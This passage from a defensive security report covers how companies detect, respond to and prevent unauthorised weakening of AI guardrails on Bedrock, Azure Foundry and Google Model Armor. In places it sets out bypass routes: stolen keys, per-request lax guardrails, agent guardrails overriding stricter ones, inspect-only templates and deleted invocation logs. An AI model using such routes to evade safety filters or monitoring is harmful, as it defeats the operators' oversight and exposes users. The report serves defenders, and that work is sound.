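The type of credential used can also help reveal an unauthorised change. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* flags Bedrock API keys used for actions such as deleting a guardrail or switching off prompt logging. Elastic regards these keys as meant for running models, and CloudTrail marks every request made with one. Elastic's examples don't include updating a guardrail, but a company could write the same test for updates. It would catch a thief who used a developer's trial key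 to change a guardrail, and would rarely raise a false alarm in a company whose administrators don't use such keys.

Amazon GuardDuty, an AWS service that searches logs for suspicious behaviour, looks at the circumstances of a change. AWS gives the example of a user who signs in from a new location and removes guardrails. GuardDuty could pick out an edit made with a stolen password among 200 routine ones, but it would probably miss an unauthorised edit by a colleague working from their usual desk.

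The policies behind automated reasoning checks have separate update and delete operations, so detecting changes to them requires a separate rule, such as Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering*. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) detects when one user sends several model requests without a guardrail within a minute, but it doesn't flag requests sent through a weakened guardrail.

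### Looking for drift

An alert depends on someone noticing a single event. A drift check compares the live configuration with the approved one, so it can find an edit weeks after everyone ignored the alert. It can also find an edit that never raised an alert, for example because the alert rule exempted the role that made the edit.

Cloud Custodian's *aws.bedrock-guardrail* describes one way to automate this. The tool can compare a guardrail with its previous revision, its revision from a chosen date, or a revision the company has locked as a reference. It takes the old revisions from AWS Config, which keeps a history of resources' settings. AWS (2025) announced in July 2025 that Config could track guardrails in its China Regions.

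If an intruder turns off address masking on Monday and makes a trivial edit on Tuesday, comparing the guardrail with its previous revision on Wednesday will show only the trivial edit. Comparing it with the approved copy will also show that masking is off. The company should keep that copy where people with update rights can't change it.

A drift check also has to retrieve the right guardrail version. At the bank, that is version 1 for the public chatbot and the draft for the staff assistant. The check should confirm that each application still specifies the version the bank approved for it.

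### Sending test prompts

A drift check can't detect that AWS has changed a filter's behaviour by updating the model behind it, or that the approved configuration was too weak from the start. The bank can test the guardrail itself by regularly sending it questions it should block. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) gives similar general advice, to verify periodically that security tools are working. Torkura (2026), in *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, argues that attack testing on Bedrock must continue after launch because models, prompts and permissions keep changing. Torkura's company sells such testing, but the argument is sound.

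The bank should send its test prompts through the public chatbot, as a customer would. This checks both that version 1 works and that the chatbot still uses it. Sending prompts directly to version 1 checks only that it works.

A refusal should count as a pass only if it comes with the guardrail's preset message or its record of the check, because the model may also refuse by itself. Questions about which shares to buy are useful here, since the model is unlikely to refuse them without the guardrail. To test the masking, the bank can put an invented address in a test file and ask the staff assistant for it. The test should also include ordinary questions, to reveal a guardrail that blocks too much.

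One good test prompt may be enough to detect that someone has removed a rule entirely, but detecting a slightly weakened filter takes more. Suppose an edit lets through 10% of prompts that the filter used to block every time. If the results are independent, a set of 20 such prompts misses the change with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 prompts, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

The table compares the three methods, assuming that the alert rule covers all guardrail updates and deletions except those by the deployment role.

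| What happened | Alert on changes | Drift check | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder weakened the draft for an hour, then put it back | Yes | Only if it ran during that hour | Only if they ran during that hour, through an application that uses the draft |
| Someone removed one rarely used word from the word filter | Yes | Yes | Only if a prompt contains that word |
| An intruder altered the approved files, and the pipeline applied them | No | No | Yes, if a prompt covers the lost protection |
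| Someone pointed the public chatbot at a weaker version | No | Only if it reads the chatbot's settings | Yes, if a prompt covers the difference |
| An AWS update made a filter less accurate | No | No | Possibly, with enough prompts |

Customers can also track a guardrail's performance with Amazon CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch*. This can provide a rougher signal of a change. If the bank's guardrail usually blocks about 40 questions a day and suddenly blocks none, someone should investigate. A quiet weekend might cause the same drop, so this works better for a busy application.

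### Responding to an unauthorised change

Suppose the bank receives an alert that someone has turned off address masking in the working draft. Elastic advises checking that a change request exists and that the identity has authority to manage guardrails. An attacker using a stolen key would pass the second check, so the bank should also ask the identity's owner about the change, preferably by phone. If nobody can confirm the change quickly, it makes sense to reverse it anyway, because a delay could expose more addresses and a mistaken reversal only means some rework for a colleague.

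An intruder who still has update rights can repeat the edit, so the bank needs to cut off their access at about the same time as it restores the guardrail. If the log shows an access key, an administrator can disable it. If the intruder got in through an application's role, as in the September 2025 intrusion, the bank must also fix the flaw that exposed the role's credentials, or the intruder can collect new ones. It should then search every Region for other actions by the same identity, especially new users and keys that would let the intruder return.

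How the bank restores the guardrail depends on what changed:

- If only the draft changed, the bank saves a copy of the altered settings as evidence and overwrites the draft with the full approved configuration. Putting back the masking alone could leave another loss unrepaired.
- If the intruder also published the draft as version 2 and moved the public chatbot to it, the quickest repair is to point the chatbot back to version 1, which the edit could not alter. The bank can then delete version 2 so that no application adopts it later.
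- If the guardrail has gone, the bank has to build a new one from the approved copy and give its identifier to every application that used the old one.

In each case the test prompts should pass before the bank treats the guardrail as restored.

The bank also needs to know which version each application was using. The entries for individual guardrail checks show this if the bank had switched them on. Otherwise, it has to work this out from each application's settings and deployment history. In this example, only the staff assistant used the altered draft, so the bank needs to review only that assistant's conversations between the edit and the repair.

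If invocation logging was on, the bank can pass the saved answers through the restored guardrail, without running a model again, to find those the guardrail would mask or block. Someone still has to read these, since filters make mistakes. AWS notes that exposed personal data may create a legal duty to notify people. If logging was off, the bank knows roughly who used the assistant and how much text passed through it, but not whose address appeared. It may then have to assume that every customer file the assistant could reach was exposed.

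AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* tells investigators to look for guardrails that someone has removed or modified. In its fictional example, an intruder with full access deletes the guardrails. The CloudTrail entries it suggests checking include guardrail deletions and lookups but not updates, so an investigator who searched only for the suggested entries would miss a weakened guardrail.

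Much of the response depends on earlier preparation. In the May 2025 presentation *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), the head of AWS's incident response team said that the fastest teams had prepared in three areas: control over software identities, logging, and decisions about containment. The bank could decide in advance, for example, who may take the staff assistant offline at two in the morning.

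### Protecting the logs

An intruder who can weaken a guardrail may also be able to hide what they do next. A single request can delete the invocation logging configuration, or overwrite it so that new prompts and answers go somewhere the company doesn't monitor. Sysdig saw intruders delete it in 2024. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* rates either change as high severity, compared with medium for a guardrail change, because losing these logs disables every alert that depends on them. Elastic advises companies to treat the logs' contents as exposed if they went to an unknown destination.

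People who can edit guardrails should therefore not be able to change logging. AWS's default policy for long-term API keys already separates these permissions, but AmazonBedrockFullAccess does not. If an intruder deleted the logging configuration, CloudTrail would still record the deletion, unless the intruder could tamper with CloudTrail too.

Separate permissions may not stop an intruder with administrator rights. Bedrock sends invocation logs only to storage in the same account and Region, where such an intruder could probably delete them. The bank can copy them promptly to an account that its application administrators can't access. *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation* (Bhatnagar) recommends Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, for copying logs between Regions. CloudTrail records and the approved copy of the guardrail need the same protection.

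Invocation logs also create a privacy risk, because they can contain personal details that customers typed and the model repeated. AWS acknowledges that some organisations leave the logs off for privacy or legal reasons, and advises those that use them to restrict access and mask sensitive data. The bank might keep full logs for 30 days and only the CloudTrail records after that. If it then discovered an edit made three months earlier, it could show who made the change but not what most of the affected customers saw.

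## Late 2026: how Microsoft and Google control changes to their filters

Customers of Microsoft and Google can also weaken the filters around their models by editing a setting. Both companies limit some of these edits in ways that AWS does not. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off the main harm filters, and Google lets an administrator set a minimum level of filtering that most editors can't go below. But neither company documents an equivalent of Bedrock's numbered versions, so an edit may reach live users without anyone publishing it.

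### How Azure attaches a filter to a model

Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where customers build applications with AI models, including OpenAI's. Microsoft's older guides call a stored set of filters a content filter configuration, and its newer ones call it a guardrail. Microsoft says the same object is called a "RAI policy" (for "responsible AI") in Azure's API. Customers edit it through Azure Resource Manager, Azure's control plane.

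A guardrail is a list of controls. Each control specifies a risk such as violence, the points at which Foundry should look for it, and whether Foundry should block or only report what it finds. To use a model, a customer creates a deployment, which applications call by name. The deployment's settings specify a guardrail, and several deployments can share one. A deployment without a custom guardrail uses Microsoft's default, which customers can't edit.

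Suppose the bank runs its public chatbot on Azure with a custom guardrail, and an intruder edits that guardrail. Microsoft doesn't describe a separate step for publishing the edit, so it would presumably affect customers as soon as the intruder saved it. On Bedrock, the same edit would stay in the working draft.

Microsoft says that creating or editing a guardrail requires the Foundry Account Owner role or a higher one. It recently renamed this role from Azure AI Account Owner, and some screens may still show the old name. Searching for only one name could miss some people who hold the role, so it is safer to search by the role's ID, which hasn't changed.

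Other roles may also allow users to update guardrails. Microsoft tells customers not to use roles whose names begin with "Cognitive Services" for Foundry work, because they give direct access to the underlying AI resource. A company that has used Azure OpenAI for years may still have such roles and should check whether any of them can edit guardrails.

### Which reductions need Microsoft's approval

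Any customer can change the severity at which a harm filter acts, but turning a filter partly or fully off requires approval. According to Microsoft, only "managed customers" can apply, and customers cannot currently become one. An intruder in a customer's account therefore can't switch off the violence filter unless the customer already has approval, in which case the intruder probably can.

An intruder can still weaken the filters a lot without approval. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* shows that any customer can set a filter to block only high-severity content, which lets low- and medium-severity content through. Ordinary customers can't delete the controls for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but they can presumably delete the others, including those for prompt attacks and personal data. Losing the personal data control would matter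 more to the bank, whose main worry is customers' home addresses.

The names of the levels make mistakes more likely. On Azure, "Low" is the strictest level because it flags content of low severity and above. Yet a Microsoft table labels it "least restrictive", and labels "High", which flags only the most severe content, "most restrictive". These labels appear to be reversed, as does Microsoft's advice to "start restrictive" by choosing higher severity thresholds. An administrator who followed that advice could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it, and a reviewer who relied on the table could approve an intruder's edit as an improvement.

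Deleting a guardrail does less damage on Azure. An editor has to detach it from every model and agent first, and a model without a custom guardrail goes back to Microsoft's default. The bank would lose its own rules but keep the main harm filters. An administrator who finds a weakened guardrail can also switch the chatbot to the default immediately and repair the custom one afterwards.

### Other guardrails that a request or an agent can use

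A caller can override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in that request. The request fails if no guardrail has that name. If the bank's developers had left a lax guardrail called "test" in the same Azure resource, anyone with an API key could use it by guessing the name.

Someone with a stolen key like those in the Storm-2139 case still couldn't edit a filter, but under Microsoft's current rules they could choose the weakest one available for their own requests. The bank can prevent this by keeping experimental guardrails in a separate resource.

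Agents can also have their own guardrails, a feature still in preview. An agent's guardrail completely replaces that of the model it uses, even if the model's is stricter. An intruder could therefore give the agent a weak guardrail and leave the model's unchanged, and an administrator who inspected only the model deployment would find nothing wrong.

### Azure Policy reports weak filters but does not block them

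Azure Policy checks a company's Azure resources against rules it chooses. Microsoft lists four ready-made rules, all in preview, that set a minimum for content filtering. A company can set each one only to "Audit" or "Disabled". "Audit" marks a deployment that falls below the minimum as non-compliant but lets it keep running. Some other rules in the list offer "Deny", including one that restricts which models a company can deploy.

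Microsoft calls these minimums guardrail policies, and Foundry has its own screen for creating them. A policy can cover a whole subscription (an Azure unit for billing and access) or a group of resources within one. According to Microsoft, only an Owner or a Resource Policy Contributor can create or edit a policy, so the bank can keep its guardrail editors from changing the minimum.

Under these policies, Azure Policy scans deployments and reports violations but does not correct them, although Microsoft says the policies "enforce guardrail requirements across all deployments". Someone has to open the weak deployment, select "Fix now" and correct the settings. Until they do, users get the weaker filter. A new or edited policy can also take up to 30 minutes to appear in Foundry, and the scan takes more time.

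Anyone who can edit the policy can exempt a single deployment from it. If the policy covers a whole subscription, they can also exempt an entire resource group. Microsoft defines the minimum as what a deployment needs to be compliant, so the scan presumably misses a weak guardrail that a caller names in a request or that someone assigns to an agent.

A company could try writing a stricter rule. Microsoft's *Control model deployment with custom policies (classic)* explains how to deny unapproved models, but not how to deny weak filters. Turbot's *Enforce Responsible AI Policy for Azure AI Foundry Deployments* offers a third-party check that each deployment uses a guardrail with an approved name. This would catch someone switching the chatbot's guardrail to an unapproved one, but it would miss an edit to the approved guardrail because the name stays the same.

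### Google's templates and floor settings

Google Cloud's screening service is called Model Armor, and its equivalent of a guardrail is a template. A template can filter hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, prompt attacks, malicious web addresses and sensitive data. For each request to Google's Gemini models, an application can name one template for the prompt and another for the answer.

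A floor setting is the minimum strictness for these templates. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, Model Armor refuses to save a new or edited template that is less strict than the floor. If the bank's floor requires the dangerous-content filter to act at medium confidence or above, an intruder who tried to make the template act only at high confidence would get an error, and the live filter would not change. Model Armor blocks the change before any user is exposed, whereas Azure Policy reports the problem afterwards.

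Google also separates the right to edit a template from the right to edit the floor. Google Cloud's Hebrew list of roles, *תפקידים והרשאות ב-Model Armor*, shows that the Model Armor Admin and Model Armor Editor roles can update and delete templates. Of the Model Armor roles, only Floor Setting Admin can change a floor. Google describes the Admin role as having "full access to all modelarmor resources", but its permissions don't include floors. A chatbot needs only the Model Armor User role, which can apply templates but not edit them.

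General-purpose roles blur this separation. In an older edition of Google Cloud's *Model Armor roles and permissions*, the basic Editor role allows changes to templates, and the Owner role allows changes to floors as well. A developer with the Editor role for a project (Google's rough equivalent of an AWS account) can therefore change its templates, even if nobody meant to give them control over safety filters. An intruder who steals an Owner's credentials can lower the floor and then weaken the template.

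### Edits that a floor does not stop

Model Armor does not check the sensitive-data filter against the floor. An intruder who could edit the chatbot's template might therefore remove the protection for home addresses while leaving the harm filters at the required level. On Gemini, that protection blocks an answer containing an address, because Model Armor doesn't pass masked text back to the application.

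A template can also detect problems without blocking them, in a mode called "inspect only". Google lists three kinds of floor violation: missing filters, confidence levels below the minimum, and weaker templates created before the floor existed. An editor could presumably switch a template to inspect only without causing any of these violations, so the filters would look correct but block nothing. A company that relies on floors should test whether they prevent this change.

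Floors lower in the hierarchy override those above them. The bank's central team could set a floor for the whole organisation to stop editors from saving weaker templates, but someone with floor rights in the chatbot's project could replace it with a weaker floor or disable it there. Turbot notes that each floor also has an enforcement switch, and that editors can save templates below the floor when the switch is off.

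A floor can also screen Gemini requests directly, which protects applications that don't name a template. An administrator has to set this up in each project, and it starts in inspect-only mode if they do so from the command line. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a template named in the request overrides the floor. A caller could therefore avoid the floor by naming a template that predates it. The bank should delete or repair such templates, and test whether a request can name a template from another project with a lower floor.

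Some requests go through unscreened even when nobody has changed the filter. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's platform skips the check and processes the request. The integration also doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs.

### Safety settings inside a Gemini request

Gemini also has filters that don't depend on Model Armor. The application sets their thresholds in each request, for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that these filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a list further down still gives a medium threshold as the default. A developer who read only that list could launch a chatbot with these filters off, believing they were on.

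According to Google's *Safety settings*, any category that a request leaves out uses the default, so an application that sets only the hate speech filter leaves the other three off.

As with Bedrock's InvokeGuardrailChecks, there is no stored guardrail to edit, so an attacker would have to change the application or send their own requests with the filters off. Neither method would remove Gemini's built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Customers can't disable these protections, according to *Understand and configure safety settings* from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers.

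A Model Armor floor that screens requests directly provides a backstop against an attacker who changes only the safety settings. If a request has its own safety settings and names no template, those filters and the floor's both run, and the stricter result applies. But Gemini ignores the floor's filters if the request names a template, and a request with both a template and safety settings returns an error.

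Google doesn't update these filters for a model it has already released. If the bank's test prompts start getting past the filters on the same model, a background update like those AWS makes is an unlikely cause, and the bank should check whether someone has changed the application.

### Finding and reversing a change

Azure's Activity Log records changes to objects in Azure Resource Manager, so it should show who edited a guardrail or attached a different one to a deployment. It wouldn't show a caller choosing another guardrail for a single request, because that happens on the data plane.

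On Google Cloud, audit logs record administrative changes to Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes two further logs, one for operations on a template and one for the prompts and answers Model Armor checks. Both are turned on or off in the template. An intruder with permission to edit the template could therefore weaken a filter and turn off the log of users' prompts, perhaps in the same edit. AWS keeps the equivalent permissions separate, at least in its default policy for API keys.

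The bank would need its own copy of the approved settings to restore a filter on either service. Google's versions of Model Armor's filters, including the "Stable" one that floors use by default, are versions of its detection software. They don't preserve the thresholds and rules that a customer chose.

The table compares the stored filters on the three services. It leaves out Gemini's per-request settings.

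| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can edit the filter | Anyone with update rights, including holders of a default long-term API key | Foundry Account Owners and higher roles, possibly some older roles | Model Armor Admins and Editors, and holders of some general roles such as project Editor |
| Limit on weakening it | None on the guardrail itself | Turning off the main harm filters needs Microsoft's approval | Editors can't save most filters below the floor |
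| Can a caller choose a weaker filter? | Yes, unless an access policy or enforced guardrail prevents it | Yes, if one exists | Yes, if one exists |
| Fixed versions of the settings | Yes | None documented | None documented |
| Record of a change | CloudTrail | Activity Log | Cloud Audit Logs |
| Does a central minimum survive a local edit? | Yes, with an enforced guardrail | No, Azure Policy only reports the violation | Mostly, unless someone changes the project's floor |

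A customer who has configured nothing is probably best off on Azure, where the main harm filters are on by default and few people can turn them off. Bedrock offers more protection to a company willing to configure it, because a local administrator can't remove a guardrail that the organisation enforces. Such a guardrail can also include the bank's ban on investment advice, which Microsoft's approval process doesn't protect.

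Trend Micro's demonstration, XM Cyber's attack paths and the alert rules from Elastic, Panther and Splunk all concern Bedrock. The documented permissions on Azure and Google Cloud also allow harmful edits, so the focus on Bedrock doesn't show that either is safer.

Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring service, raises a high-severity finding when a template is below the floor, but only for customers on its Premium or Enterprise tier. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud can alert a company to jailbreak attempts. Those alerts use Foundry's detection of attacks in users' prompts, so the bank should test whether they stop when someone removes the prompt-attack control.

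The bank could write the missing alerts itself. On Azure, these should cover edits to guardrails, changes to which guardrail a deployment or agent uses, and new exemptions from a guardrail policy. On Google Cloud, an alert for floor changes would be especially useful. Developers may adjust templates every week, but few people have a reason to change a floor, so the security team could investigate every floor change.
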